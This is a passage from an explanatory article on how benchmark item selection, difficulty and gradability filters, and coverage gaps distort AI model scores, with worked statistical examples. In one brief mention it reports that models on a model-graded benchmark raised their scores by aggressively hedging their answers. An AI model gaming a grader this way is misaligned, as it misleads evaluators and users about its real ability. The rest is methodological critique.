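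These spreads are closer to an upper limit than to a typical error, because a test that contains only the hardest tenth of items is an extreme case. A second experiment by Kovatchev and Lease gives a more realistic figure. They tried to predict how a model's score would change between SQuAD as a whole and the questions on a single topic. Assuming no change gave an average error of 5.9 points, so switching to one topic typically moved a score by about that much, though some of the movement is due to chance because each topic has fewer items. Using the measured differences in the six features cut the error to 4.1 points.

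Klearman and colleagues come closest to studying a specialised field. They examined NFCorpus, which tests how well search systems find medical documents. This matters for language models that look things up before answering. They grouped about 3,600 documents into 326 clusters by topic and checked where the benchmark's 323 queries fell. Twenty-six clusters contained 17.3% of the documents but only 1.1% of the queries. The cluster on immune cells and their functions, for example, had 122 documents and one query. The search system tended to do worse on the few queries in these neglected clusters, so its average score probably overstates its overall performance.

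They then compared a search model from OpenAI with one from Cohere on 1,000 resampled versions of the benchmark. OpenAI's model won 32.2% of the time when every query counted equally and 63.3% when every cluster did. Neither figure is close to 0% or 100%, so the two models were not far apart. Still, a buyer who looked only at the average would probably have chosen Cohere's model because of a weighting that nobody had deliberately set. The cluster weights don't match the real shares of users' questions either. A library may hold 122 documents on immune cells because scientists publish a lot about them, while its readers mostly ask about diet.

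These experiments show that changing the mix of questions can move scores by several points and reorder models with similar scores. They don't establish how large the bias is on a typical professional benchmark, because calculating it requires the actual share of each kind of question in the profession's work, and none of these researchers had those figures.

### Evenness is a different property

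A benchmark maker who doesn't know the real share of each category might at least check whether one category dominates. In *The Flaw of Averages*, Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025) propose a measure for this called Harmony. It runs from 0 to 1 and is meant to be high when a benchmark's categories are similar in size and a model does about equally well in all of them.

The calculation has three steps. With μ as the model's average score, each category first gets a closeness value, which is 1 if the model's accuracy there equals the average and falls towards 0 as the two diverge:

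Kₕ = exp(−((aₕ − μ) / s)²)

Here, s sets how quickly closeness falls. It is 1.4826 times the median distance of the category accuracies from their own median, with a minimum of 0.02. Each category's closeness is then multiplied by its share of the benchmark, and the results are scaled to add up to 1:

pₕ = bₕKₕ / Σ bⱼKⱼ

Finally, Harmony is the entropy of these values, a standard measure of how evenly something is spread, divided by its maximum for k categories:

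H = −(1 / log k) · Σ pₕ log pₕ

Uzunoğlu and colleagues calculated Harmony for 36 models on 19 multiple-choice benchmarks, grouping questions by how similar a model's predictions on them were. Some benchmarks were quite lopsided. In ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, biology outweighed physics, chemistry and geography. When the researchers removed near-duplicate items, accuracy changed significantly on the benchmarks with low Harmony and stayed about the same on those with high Harmony. They take this as a sign that low Harmony makes an average misleading. However, they removed up to half of the items from the low-Harmony benchmarks and as few as 5% from the others, so larger changes were to be expected on the low-Harmony benchmarks.

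A more basic limitation of Harmony is that it uses the benchmark's own shares, bₕ, and not the shares in real work, wₕ. If a clinic's work were 70% diagnosis, 20% treatment and 10% paperwork, a benchmark with exactly those shares would be ideal, but a model equally accurate in all three categories would get a Harmony of only 0.73.

The measure can also rank uneven models above even ones. In the medical example, it gives 0.59 for Model A, whose accuracies run from 50% to 90%, and 0.15 for Model B, whose accuracies run from 75% to 80%. Because s depends on how much the model's own accuracies vary, a 3.5-point deviation counts as large for Model B even though a 12-point deviation counts as small for Model A. Using only three categories makes the example a harsh test, but the measure depends on s however many categories there are. A table of accuracies by category shows unevenness more directly.

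### Reweighting and its price

If the real shares are known, which usually requires a separate study of the field, reweighting the items can correct the score. Each item gets the weight wₕ / bₕ. In the medical example, a diagnosis item counts 0.43 times, a treatment item 1.5 times and a paperwork item 4 times. Model A's score becomes 68% and Model B's 76.5%, the same as in the clinic.

The price is precision. Out of 1,000 items, the 100 on paperwork now determine 40% of the score, so a few lucky answers there matter a great deal. The survey statistician Leslie Kish devised a simple measure of the loss, the *effective sample size*. It is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares:

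(700 × 0.43 + 200 × 1.5 + 100 × 4)² / (700 × 0.43² + 200 × 1.5² + 100 × 4²) ≈ 459

The reweighted benchmark is about as precise as an unweighted one with 459 items. Reweighting raises Model A's standard error from 1.2 to about 2.2 points, but it is well worthwhile because it removes a bias of 14 points. On a small benchmark, reweighting can add more error than it removes. With 100 items in the same proportions, reweighting Model B's score would remove a bias of 2 points and raise its standard error from 4.1 to 6.4.

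Benchmark makers who know the target shares before they collect items can avoid most of this loss. Sampling in those proportions makes reweighting unnecessary, as Hait (2026) points out in *Target-Aware Sequential Inference*, a statistical paper on comparing systems across mixed populations. With 300 diagnosis items, 300 on treatment and 400 on paperwork, Model A's standard error would be about 1.4 points. Neyman allocation, a classical rule that Hait restates, can do slightly better by also considering how much results vary within a category and what an item costs. It sets the number of items in each category in proportion to wₕσₕ / √cₕ, where σₕ is the standard deviation of results in the category and cₕ is the cost per item. If experts have to grade the paperwork by hand at four times the cost of other items, the rule halves the number of paperwork items relative to the rest. The score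 then needs some reweighting, but it is more precise for the same budget.

Reweighting can't make up for a category with no data, like the six specialties without a rating in the OpenEvidence study, and reweighting only the remaining categories can mislead. If the benchmark had no paperwork questions, an analyst might weight the other two categories equally, to match their equal shares in the clinic. Model A would then score 80% and Model B 77.5%, so the wrong model would be ahead again, even though the adjustment looks careful. The analyst could conclude only that Model A's score in the clinic is between 48% and 88%, and Model B's between 46.5% and 86.5%, depending on how each handles paperwork.

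Untypical items cause a subtler problem. Let a′ₕ be the model's accuracy on the benchmark's items in a category and aₕ its accuracy on real tasks in that category. The total gap then has two parts:

gap = Σ (bₕ − wₕ) · a′ₕ + Σ wₕ · (a′ₕ − aₕ)

Reweighting corrects only the error that comes from the categories' shares, and it can magnify the error from unrepresentative items within a category. Suppose the benchmark's paperwork items all use tidy forms, on which Model B gets 75%, while it would get 55% on the clinic's incomplete ones. When paperwork has its original 10% share, those 20 extra points add 2 points to Model B's score. When reweighting raises the share to 40%, they add 8. The categories that need the largest weights are those with too few items, and the benchmark's makers may also have given those items the least attention.

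Another approach doesn't need the shares. *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences*, a February 2026 paper, starts with a group of models and a record of which ones people prefer for the intended use. A program then looks for item weights that make the benchmark rank those models in the preferred order, in the hope that the same weights will also rank new models correctly. This could help someone who has many user comparisons and no breakdown of the work. But the weights needn't reflect how often a task occurs. An arithmetic item could get a large weight just because the preferred models happen to be good at arithmetic.

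### Shorter versions keep the same mix

Running a large benchmark on every new model is expensive, so researchers have developed methods that can save a lot of money by estimating the full score from a small part of the benchmark. These methods don't correct selection bias, because the score they estimate is still the benchmark score. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses*, a paper from November 2026, defines a model's true score as its score on the benchmark's own questions. By that definition, a perfect estimate for Model A is 82%, although it would get 68% in the clinic. A random tenth of the benchmark would contain about 70 diagnosis items and 10 paperwork items, the same proportions as the full benchmark.

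A carefully selected subset may not predict the full benchmark score any better than a random one. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) compared 11 prediction methods on 19 benchmarks in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*. Most did worse than drawing items at random and using a regression to fill in the missing results. All 11 relied on new models resembling old ones, and accuracy fell markedly for the models people usually most want to test, those stronger than the models the method had learned from.

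Some subsets are supposed to correct the mix as well as shorten the test. Kjorvezir, Djukanović and colleagues (2026) describe one in *Consistent and Distinctive*. A program converts every question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then draws a graph that links questions with similar meanings. It looks for the largest set of questions with no links between them. If a benchmark has fifty near-identical chemistry questions, only one should survive, so chemistry no longer dominates. (The paper's formal definition links questions that are far apart, which would produce a set of similar questions. This contradicts its stated aim, and it is unclear which version the team ran.)

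Kjorvezir and colleagues tested the method on four benchmarks with results from 66 models. With moderate settings, it removed 37% to 45% of the questions and hardly changed the ranking of models. The correlation with the full ranking was 0.992, where 1 means identical order. With the most aggressive settings, which removed around 90% of the questions, the correlation fell to 0.905 on average. They argue that a different ranking can be an improvement, because the full benchmark may have given too much weight to some topics. That is possible, but a ranking can also change because the subset is small or because the method removed the wrong questions. Without the real share of each topic to compare against, we can't tell from how closely the rankings agree whether either mix of questions is right.

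The team acknowledges that specialised fields are difficult for this method. It assumes that questions with similar meanings test similar abilities, which may not hold for highly domain-specific benchmarks, and it can merge sub-fields that the numerical representation fails to separate. For example, two questions might ask how to treat the same infection with the same symptoms, but in one of them the patient is pregnant. The program could discard either question because the texts are almost identical, even though the safe drug may differ. Removing duplicates also pushes a benchmark towards equal coverage of topics, which makes it less representative of fields where a few complaints dominate the work.

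### One average or several scores?

An average is useful when someone has to choose one model for a known mix of work. The clinic in the example needs one model for everything and knows what share of its work is of each kind, so it should pick Model B, which has the higher average when weighted by those shares.

Readers of a published benchmark mostly have different mixes of questions, which its makers don't know. Klearman and colleagues therefore argue that scores by category should be the main result, because these scores don't depend on the mix. Readers can use them to calculate an average for their own mix, which they couldn't do with only an overall average. A hospital that wants help only with diagnosis can see from the table that Model A is the better choice, and an insurer that wants help with paperwork can see that Model B is. The clinic could also see that using Model A for diagnosis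 and Model B for the rest would raise its accuracy to 79.5%, higher than either model alone.

Scores by category need more items, however. Model A's 50% on paperwork comes from 100 items and has a standard error of 5 points. With 20 items, the standard error would be 11 points, and if a benchmark had 30 categories of that size, some would almost certainly look like weaknesses by chance. Hait considers an evaluator who requires a reliable interval for every category at once and builds the overall comparison from those intervals. In a simplified case with J equally important categories, the interval for the overall difference between two systems is at least √J times as wide as it would be if the evaluator pooled all the results. For 30 categories, it is at least about 5.5 times as wide, and narrowing it to the pooled width would take about 30 times as many items.

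The number of items therefore limits how many categories a benchmark can score separately. A benchmark with 1,000 items can support separate scores for five or ten broad kinds of work, but not for 200 diseases. Publishing each item's result and category takes almost no extra work and lets readers merge categories or apply their own weights.

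## What happens when questions are kept because they are hard or easy to grade?

Benchmark makers rarely keep every question they collect. Some removals are harmless, such as dropping a duplicate or a question with a missing image. But makers also drop questions that current models already answer correctly, because those no longer distinguish between strong models, and questions they can't grade easily and consistently. Either practice can make a sample less representative of a field's work.

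### The difficulty filter

To build a hard test, benchmark makers run candidate questions through one or more existing models and drop the ones the models answer correctly.

Suppose models A and B each answer 80% of 1,000 candidate questions correctly, and the benchmark's makers keep only the 200 questions that A got wrong. A then scores 0% on the finished benchmark. If B's errors are independent of A's, B answers 80% of those 200 correctly. The benchmark therefore shows an 80-point gap between two models that did equally well on the candidate questions.

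Real models often fail the same questions, partly because they learn from similar text. If B shares half of A's failures, it answers 100 of the 200 questions correctly and scores 50%. The gap is smaller, but it still comes entirely from how the questions were filtered.

Models also don't always give the same answer twice. If A's failures were pure chance, A would return to 80% on a second run of the questions it failed, and the filter would have found no hard questions. Most cases probably fall between pure chance and consistent failure. Suppose A can never answer 100 of the 1,000 candidates and has an 8-in-9 chance on each of the other 900, which still averages 80%. About half of the 200 questions it fails are then due to chance, and it would score about 44% on a second run of those 200.

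Filtering questions with several models handicaps all of those models. If the makers drop every question that either A or B answers correctly, and the two models' errors are independent, 40 questions remain and both models score zero. A third model that answered only 70% of the candidates correctly, with errors independent of theirs, would score 70% on the remaining questions and look far better than either.

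The filter also changes the mix of topics. Suppose 500 candidate questions concern diagnosis and 500 concern paperwork. If the filter model correctly answers 90% of the diagnosis questions and 50% of the paperwork questions, the benchmark will contain 50 questions on diagnosis and 250 on paperwork. Reweighting can restore the equal split between topics, but it can't bring back the easy diagnosis questions that the filter removed.

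### How much does the filter model suffer?

Experiments on an earlier generation of models showed the handicap that the example predicts. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) filtered four general language benchmarks with each of 18 models in turn. For each model, they trained many simple classifiers on its internal representation of the questions and removed the questions that enough of the classifiers got right. Most of the 18 models scored between 80% and 90% on the full version of MNLI. After filtering with one of the strongest models, none scored above 45%, where guessing would score about 33%.

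Almost every model dropped in the ranking, often by several places, when it was tested on questions filtered with its own base model, and none rose. Even excluding those cases, rankings changed depending on which model did the filtering. Some of that instability is noise, as Phang and colleagues acknowledge, because a few questions can change the order of models with similar scores. The drops under a model's own base-model filter are harder to dismiss as noise because they were consistently in one direction.

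The same effect seemed to occur when people wrote questions to fool a particular model. In two rounds of ANLI, the writers worked against RoBERTa-Large, which then scored well below chance. Scores that low reflect how the writers chose the questions more than the model's ability.

Newer work on legal questions suggests that the problem persists with current models, although the filter there had a different purpose. A model can sometimes pick the right option in a multiple-choice test without seeing the question, for instance because the correct option has a telltale wording. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) examined what happens when benchmark makers remove the questions that one model can answer this way, and reports that GPT-5.6 could still answer 51.5% of the remaining questions without seeing them, even though the filter model no longer could. Models also seemed to score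 lower on the remaining questions if their blind choices resembled the filter model's. That pattern rests on twelve data points, one of which accounts for much of it, and the paper presents it only as a hypothesis to test.

The bias could also favor the filter models if makers select for safe or agreeable answers instead of failures. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese benchmark of medical safety, checked for this by comparing 15 models from the five families that had helped filter its questions with three general-purpose models that had played no part. It also subtracted each model's average and each question's average so that differences in model quality and question difficulty would not obscure the bias. Other benchmark makers could copy the check with little effort, though three outside models are a small comparison group.

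### Wrong answers look like hard questions

*Humanity's Last Exam* consists of 2,500 expert-level questions with short or multiple-choice answers. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI organised it, and experts in many fields wrote the questions. The organisers tried each question on leading models and rejected it if the models could answer it. Human experts then reviewed the remaining questions.

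*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes the low scores of the tested models as "partially by design". When the organisers tested the models again, some scored above zero, which the paper attributes to noise in the models' answers. This is a small instance of the second-run effect from the example.

More seriously, a filter that keeps the questions a model fails also keeps questions with mistakes in the answer key. If a question's reference answer is wrong, a model that answers correctly is marked as failing, and the question passes the filter. Suppose 20 of 1,000 candidate questions have wrong reference answers, and the filter model never gives the same wrong answers. If it answers 80% of the other 980 correctly, it fails 196 of them, and the 20 bad questions make up 9% of the benchmark. If it answers 98% correctly, it fails only about 20, and about half of the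 benchmark's questions have wrong reference answers. Better filter models therefore make the problem worse unless someone carefully checks the questions that pass.

Keeping hard questions also seems to favour questions that people disagree about. On the two benchmarks where Phang and colleagues had five annotators' labels for each item, filtering with stronger models left items with lower agreement. These items could be ambiguous, mislabelled or just difficult for people too.

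Reviewers for *Humanity's Last Exam* did not have to verify an answer fully if that would take more than five minutes. FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching the scientific literature, later audited the chemistry and biology questions using human experts and AI. It concluded that about 29% (± 3.7 points) of the text-only questions had answers that published research directly contradicts. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reported the audit and the smaller, vetted set of questions that FutureHouse released in response.

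The organisers' own check, reported by Phan and colleagues, found lower expert disagreement rates of 15.4% for the exam overall and about 18% for biology, chemistry and health. The 18% figure rose to 25% under conditions closer to FutureHouse's, so much of the difference from FutureHouse's 29% probably comes from the method. Disagreement also isn't proof of error, since an expert can be wrong about a correct answer. But 18% is a lot when leading models may be only a few points apart. If all of those answers were wrong, a chemist who made no mistakes could score only about 82%, and a model could score higher by making the same mistakes as the question writers.

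The filter is unlikely to explain all of these errors, because obscure questions are hard to write correctly and the five-minute rule let some mistakes through. But the filter can make the error rate much higher among accepted questions than among submitted ones.

Most models initially scored below 10% on the exam. *Watson & Holmes* (2026), a paper on another reasoning benchmark, gives about 38% as the top score on the exam's public leaderboard. AI Stats, a website that collects companies' reported results, lists 64.7% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview with tools in April 2026. The later models did answer more of the exam's questions, but the rise in scores exaggerates how much models improved on expert questions in general, because the filter had removed the questions that earlier models could answer.

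A hospital can also learn very little from the overall score. According to *ReThinker* (2026), mathematics makes up 45% of the exam's text-only questions, and biology and medicine make up about 10%. A model could gain several points by improving only at mathematics.

### Hard for models, or hard for doctors?

HealthBench Hard is a subset of HealthBench, OpenAI's set of health conversations. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) describes it as 1,000 conversations that were especially difficult for the leading models of the time. Average scores on them were low, often near zero.

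HealthBench adds points for desirable features of a reply and subtracts points for undesirable ones, as *ClinConsensus* (2026) explains when comparing it with a Chinese medical benchmark. Selecting conversations with low scores favors those that are clinically difficult, but also those where models share a bad habit, such as failing to ask a follow-up question, and those whose criteria demand something that many good doctors would leave out.

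*OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* tested a medical assistant only on the Hard subset, partly because of the subset's relevance to high-stakes situations. But a question's difficulty for models is weak evidence of danger to patients. The two may overlap, but someone has to check how much. Any current model should know that a patient with crushing chest pain needs an ambulance, so that conversation is unlikely to appear in a list of model failures. A mistake there would still be far more serious than an incomplete answer about a rare vitamin deficiency.

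A new assistant that had no role in choosing the 1,000 conversations has an advantage over the older models whose failures determined the choice, just as Model B had over Model A, so comparisons between them need care. HealthBench also has a Consensus subset of 3,671 conversations, each with at least one criterion that physicians agreed on. If enough conversations belong to both subsets, reporting results on them separately could help distinguish difficult cases from contentious grading.

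### The gradability filter

A test can also leave out work because nobody can write a reliable grading rule for it. A lawyer's negotiation of a lease, for example, has no single correct result, since a good outcome depends on what the client wants and what the landlord will accept. Test makers who keep only tasks with checkable answers will therefore leave out the negotiation but can keep a calculation of the rent owed under the signed lease.

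*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, June 2026) openly selects tasks that can be graded clearly. It tests AI agents, which are models that can operate software and work through many steps, on projects that professionals had already completed, often over days or weeks. Every task must have either an output that code can check or an unambiguous rubric tied to something observable. The benchmark rejects "Design an RPG game with monsters" because it has no checkable target. It accepts reproducing an existing game, because a program can compare the map, the characters' attributes and the state of events with the original.

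As the example shows, makers can meet the rule by changing a task instead of dropping it. Reproducing a game requires a lot of technical skill, but a studio that hires a designer mostly wants something new. Similarly, the *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* page from Snorkel AI, which helps fund the benchmark, lists a sample legal task in which an agent computes fees from a billing register under a jurisdiction's rules. This is real legal-office work with a definite total, but it involves much less judgement than advising the client whether to sue.

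The filter also applies before anyone submits a task. The team began with 1,016 occupational entries in O*NET, a US government database of jobs, and used GPT-4o mini to look for computer-based work that requires expertise and produces objectively checkable results. After merging related entries, 117 occupation codes remained. The team grouped the work into 51 subfields and added four for newer kinds of work. The benchmark covers all 55 subfields, but the list already excluded work without checkable results.

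#### Scoring by code

Most tasks begin with a pass-or-fail condition. In one manufacturing task, an agent writes instructions for a cutting machine. A program first checks whether the tool would collide with anything or cut into the part where it shouldn't. If it would, the score is zero. Otherwise, the program simulates the finished part and compares its surface with a hidden reference:

score = 0.70 × (share of surface within 0.3 mm) + 0.30 × (share within 2.0 mm)

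If 60% of the surface is within 0.3 mm and 90% is within 2.0 mm, the agent gets 0.42 + 0.27 = 0.69. The condition makes sense here, because a nearly perfect shape is worth little if the instructions would break the machine.

In other tasks, failing a simple requirement can keep a lot of useful work from counting toward the score. One agent had to turn an orchestral recording into a printed score, a music file and a screenshot. It produced the music file, but the printed score and screenshot weren't confirmed, so it got zero before the grading program compared any notes. A client might be annoyed by the missing files but still value an accurate transcription.

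Code grades 93.2% of the task types in the public code. A model grades the rest, such as rendered scenes, but Sun, Han and colleagues limit it to narrow yes-or-no questions, for example whether two screenshots show the same map. If a task can be graded only by asking a model whether the result looks right, they reject it or rework it until it has a checkable product.

#### What the scores measure

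In the June 2026 paper, the best combination, GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's Codex, fully completed 24.0% of the public tasks. It passed 38.1% of the "Near-Term" tasks, 22.7% of the "Full-Spectrum" tasks and none of the 38 "Last-Exam" tasks. The paper defines the easiest and hardest groups largely by how agents performed, although the names suggest an independent scale of difficulty. It describes "Near-Term" tasks as ones that leading agents can partly complete and "Last-Exam" tasks as ones that most agents fail completely. A pass rate near zero on the hardest group is therefore partly a result of the sorting, like Model A's zero. The "Full-Spectrum" figure is a better guide to breadth because that group includes at least one task from every subfield.

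The public tasks are also harder than the full collection, as the team found by running Claude Opus 4.7 on both. It still calls the public set representative because pass rates by field were strongly correlated, at 0.89. This means the model tended to do well in the same fields on both sets, but overall scores can still differ. Here they did, because the public set contains all of the "Last-Exam" tasks.

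Newer models score much higher. On version 1.1, which has 122 tasks, Snorkel AI lists Gemini 4 Carbon first with a pass rate of 45.9%, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 and Kimi 3.1 Pro, tied at 43.4%, and GPT-6 Astra at 42.6%. Sampling error alone is about 4.5 points for a single score, so these results are weak evidence for how the four models rank.

The choice of tasks matters at least as much. An archived page for the earlier 147-task version, Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam*, lists scores of 38.2% for Opus 5.5 and 34.2% for GPT-6 Astra. On the new version, their scores are 5.2 and 8.4 points higher, and the gap between them is less than 1 point, down from 4. Repeated runs vary, so the change in tasks may not explain all of the difference, but a reader comparing scores across the two versions could easily mistake the increase for progress.

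### Why keep hard, checkable questions at all?

A benchmark can consist mostly of questions that are too easy to help compare models. Suppose two models score 97% and 98% on 1,000 questions, and both answer the same 900 easy ones correctly. Their scores differ only on the other 100, where they get 70% and 80%. With 1,000 questions of that harder kind, the same 10-point gap would be about five standard errors wide, compared with less than two for the original 1-point gap. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), a study of 56 benchmarks, excluded four because the models' scores were too close to the ceiling to rank them reliably.

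This is a strong argument for using hard tests to compare models. It works best if experts or older models identify the hard questions, so that none of the models being compared affects the selection. The 10-point lead also shouldn't be presented as a lead across all of the field's work, because if hard questions are a tenth of that work, the better model is ahead by 1 point overall.

Checkable answers have a similar advantage, because anyone with an agent's saved files can rerun the grading code and get the same result. A model used as a judge may change when its developer updates it. Looser grading can also reward evasive answers. *ShellBench* (2026) notes that APEX-Agents, a test of banking, consulting and legal tasks, uses a model to grade answers against rubrics. Mercor (2026), the company behind APEX-Agents, found in July that models were raising their scores by aggressively hedging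 their answers. After Mercor stopped rewarding this, Claude Fable 5.1 stayed first with 68.6%, but rankings changed throughout the rest of the table.

Grading code can be consistently wrong. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, describe expert-written tasks with unstated assumptions, incomplete specifications and brittle grading that human reviewers can't reliably catch. Terminal-Bench (2026), which tests agents that work through a computer's command line, needed fixes to 28 of its 89 tasks. Most of the agents retested after the fixes scored higher, by up to 12.1%. Some of those faults would previously have been mistaken for difficulty. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* excluded another four benchmarks because exact-match grading ranked models more by how well they followed the required format than by their ability.

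A hard, checkable test can support the claim that a model completed particular difficult tasks. It can also show whether newer models complete more of the same tasks, and it can rank models on that kind of work if they were not used to filter the questions. Phan and colleagues say that a high score on *Humanity's Last Exam* would show expert-level performance on closed questions with verifiable answers but would not by itself show that a model can do research independently.

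Sun, Han and colleagues go further and say that an agent which passes their exams has shown it is ready for sustained, valuable work in that profession. Their selection of tasks doesn't support this. Version 1.1 has only two legal tasks, so an agent could pass both without ever advising a client. Gemini 4 Carbon's score of 45.9% also doesn't mean that it can do 45.9% of professional work. The real share could be higher, because the benchmark leaves out routine tasks that take a few minutes, or lower, because it leaves out negotiation and open-ended design.

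Makers can fix part of this by keeping some of the questions that the difficulty filter would discard. In the example of Models A and B, they could keep the 200 questions that A failed and add a random 80 of the 800 it answered correctly, counting each of those 80 ten times. A's weighted score, based on its original answers, is then (0 + 80 × 10) / 1,000, or 80%. If B's errors are independent of A's, B should get about 160 of the hard questions and 64 of the others right, so its weighted score would be about (160 + 64 × 10) / 1,000, also 80%. The makers could report scores on the hard questions separately to compare strong models, and use the weighted score for claims about the original candidate questions.

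Tasks that code can't grade need human graders, which costs more. GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark that spans 44 occupations, has experts compare a model's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. Developers who grade a benchmark mainly by code could add a small random sample of the tasks they would otherwise reject and pay experts to grade those. Even a few dozen would give a rough idea of whether models do much better or worse on work that code can't check.

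## How can the coverage of a field be checked?

Finding what a benchmark leaves out requires comparing its items with an independent description of the field, such as an official list of jobs, the judgement of a panel of experts, a collection of documents or a published guideline. These sources can differ in what they include, so the same benchmark may appear to cover nearly all of the field in one comparison and much less in another.

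### Blueprints

Coverage is easiest to control before anyone writes an item. GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, has an unusually explicit blueprint. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP, which include health care, finance and manufacturing. They assigned each occupation to the sector that employs the most people in it. They then looked for the five mainly digital occupations with the highest total wages in each sector. That would make 45 occupations, but the final list has 44.

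The team used the US government's O*NET database to decide which occupations were mainly digital. O*NET lists the tasks in each occupation and rates their frequency, importance and relevance. GPT-4o labelled each task as digital or not. The team then divided each rating by the maximum on its scale and averaged the three results to get the task's weight. For example, a task rated 3.5 out of 7 for frequency, 4 out of 5 for importance and 90 out of 100 for relevance would get (0.5 + 0.8 + 0.9) / 3, or about 0.73. An occupation counted as mainly digital if its digital tasks had at least 60% of the total weight.

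Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote tasks based on their own work. They produced 30 for each occupation, or 1,320 in all, and labelled each one with the O*NET tasks it involved. Other professionals rated how representative the tasks were of the occupation, and the average rating was 4.43 out of 5.

GDPval's selection procedure lets an outsider see where its gaps come from. Construction and farming are missing because each makes up less than 5% of GDP. An occupation that is 61% digital gets 30 tasks, while one that is 59% digital gets none. Each included occupation makes up about 2.3% of the benchmark, regardless of how many people work in it. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) reweights GDPval by giving each sector its share of GDP and dividing that share among the sector's occupations by employment, which gives sales and management the most weight.

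The blueprint has less control over the mix of tasks within an occupation. The frequency ratings helped to select the occupations, but the professionals chose which tasks to submit. The O*NET list is also American. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026) points out that the tasks in an occupation differ between regions, and that O*NET has dropped, added and re-rated tasks over twelve updates since 2023.

A blueprint also can't guarantee that an item resembles the work in its category. GDPval leaves out tasks that require proprietary software or communication with other people, and its prompts supply all the necessary context. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to 42% of their original length on average, removing details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse. The long and short versions cover the same occupations and O*NET tasks, so counting categories would not distinguish them.

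Medicine has no equally convenient list of clinicians' tasks, so Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2025) made one in *MedHELM*. They took tasks from a review of published studies that had tested language models in health care, and a clinician helped them organize these into 98 tasks, 21 subcategories and five broad categories. They then surveyed 29 clinicians from 14 specialties, who put 96.7% of the subcategories in the intended category. This shows that the labels are clear, but not that the list is complete. Some labels also make the intended category obvious, such as "Documenting Patient Visits", which belongs under clinical documentation.

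The survey's other, more useful question asked clinicians how much of routine medical work the list covered. They gave it 4.21 out of 5 on average and left 107 comments, which Bedi and colleagues used to expand the list to 121 tasks in 22 subcategories. The increase of 23 tasks suggests that the first list left out some work because the researchers whose studies it came from had overlooked it, though some of the new tasks may just be old ones divided more finely. The clinicians did not estimate how often each task comes up, so the list can show whether a benchmark includes discharge notes but not how many it should have.

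Another way to test a blueprint is to have a second team build a benchmark from the same plan and compare the scores. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) did something similar by generating synthetic benchmarks for individual occupations and comparing the scores with GDPval's. The average rank correlation was 0.67, which is moderate agreement (1 would mean identical rankings). Both projects relied on O*NET, so they could agree perfectly and still miss work that O*NET doesn't list.

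### Expert panels

Experts can also judge items that already exist. In 1975, C. H. Lawshe proposed that each member of a panel rate an item as essential, useful but not essential, or not necessary. If n of N experts call it essential, its *content validity ratio* is:

CVR = (n − N/2) / (N/2)

The ratio runs from −1, when no expert calls the item essential, to +1, when all of them do. If 8 of 10 experts call it essential, the ratio is (8 − 5) / 5 = 0.6.

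If eight of ten experts rate an item "essential", the content validity ratio is 0.6, which falls just short of the usual standard. *Critical values for Lawshe's content validity ratio* (Ayre and Scally, 2014) calculates how many experts must agree before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. If ten experts each tossed a coin to decide, eight or more would choose "essential" about 5.5% of the time, slightly above the conventional limit of 5%. Nine or more would do so only 1.1% of the time, so a panel of ten needs nine votes, or a ratio of 0.8. With 15 experts, 12 votes are enough, even though the ratio is again 0.6.

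Passing this test means only that the experts probably agree on an item. A set of 50 questions about drug doses could get a perfect average while leaving out everything else doctors do, because the panel votes only on the questions it is given. Removing items with low ratios can even reduce coverage. Suppose a panel for a general medical benchmark has ten doctors, two of them paediatricians. If only those two call a question about newborns essential, its ratio is −0.6 and it is removed, along with most other questions that matter to a single specialty.

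A small panel may also agree only because questions are revised until every expert approves them. For *Reliability, Quality, and Readability of Freely Available Large Language Models*, Coskun, Inan and colleagues (2026) wrote 24 questions about perforated peptic ulcers, which are ulcers that have made a hole in the wall of the stomach or upper bowel. Three experienced surgeons rated each question from 1 to 4 for relevance, clarity and applicability. The team used a related measure, the content validity index, which is the share of experts who give an item 3 or 4. They required a 3 or 4 from all three surgeons and revised any question that fell short until it met that standard. The revisions may well have improved the questions, but the procedure could end only in unanimity, so the final agreement is poor evidence that the questions are good.

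Larger panels can help, but only if enough people rate each item. *L2-Bench* (Edgell, Kennedy et al., 2026) tests how well models help to design lessons and assessments for people learning English as a second language. A panel of 221 practitioners in 45 countries gave 1,447 ratings to 474 items, and the average rating for authenticity was 4.42 out of 5. But each item had only about three raters, whose agreement was weak, and consistent differences in how strict the raters were accounted for between 27% and 33% of the variation in ratings. An item could therefore get a low rating mainly because its raters were strict. The paper concludes that averages for the benchmark's 12 broad competencies are more informative than results for single items.

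A benchmark can consist of realistic tasks and still cover its field poorly. A teacher can find every task realistic without noticing that none concerns an anxious student. A panel might find more gaps if its members listed every task they did in the previous week before seeing any benchmark items. The benchmark's makers could then check how many of those tasks the benchmark includes.

### Counting categories

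Once someone has labelled every item with its category and chosen a minimum number of items, coverage is a matter of arithmetic. If nₕ is the number of items in category h, m is the minimum and wₕ is the weight of the category, then:

coverage = Σ wₕ · [nₕ ≥ m]

A category counts as covered if the benchmark has enough items for it. A plain count gives every category the same weight, while weighting categories by their share of working hours can give a very different result. In an invented example, a field has 20 categories and a benchmark covers 12 of them, which together take up 35% of the hours people work in the field. Coverage is then 60% by plain count and 35% by working hours.

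| Minimum items per category | Categories covered | Coverage by count | Coverage by hours worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 of 20 | 60% | 35% |
| 5 | 8 of 20 | 40% | 28% |
| 20 | 3 of 20 | 15% | 18% |

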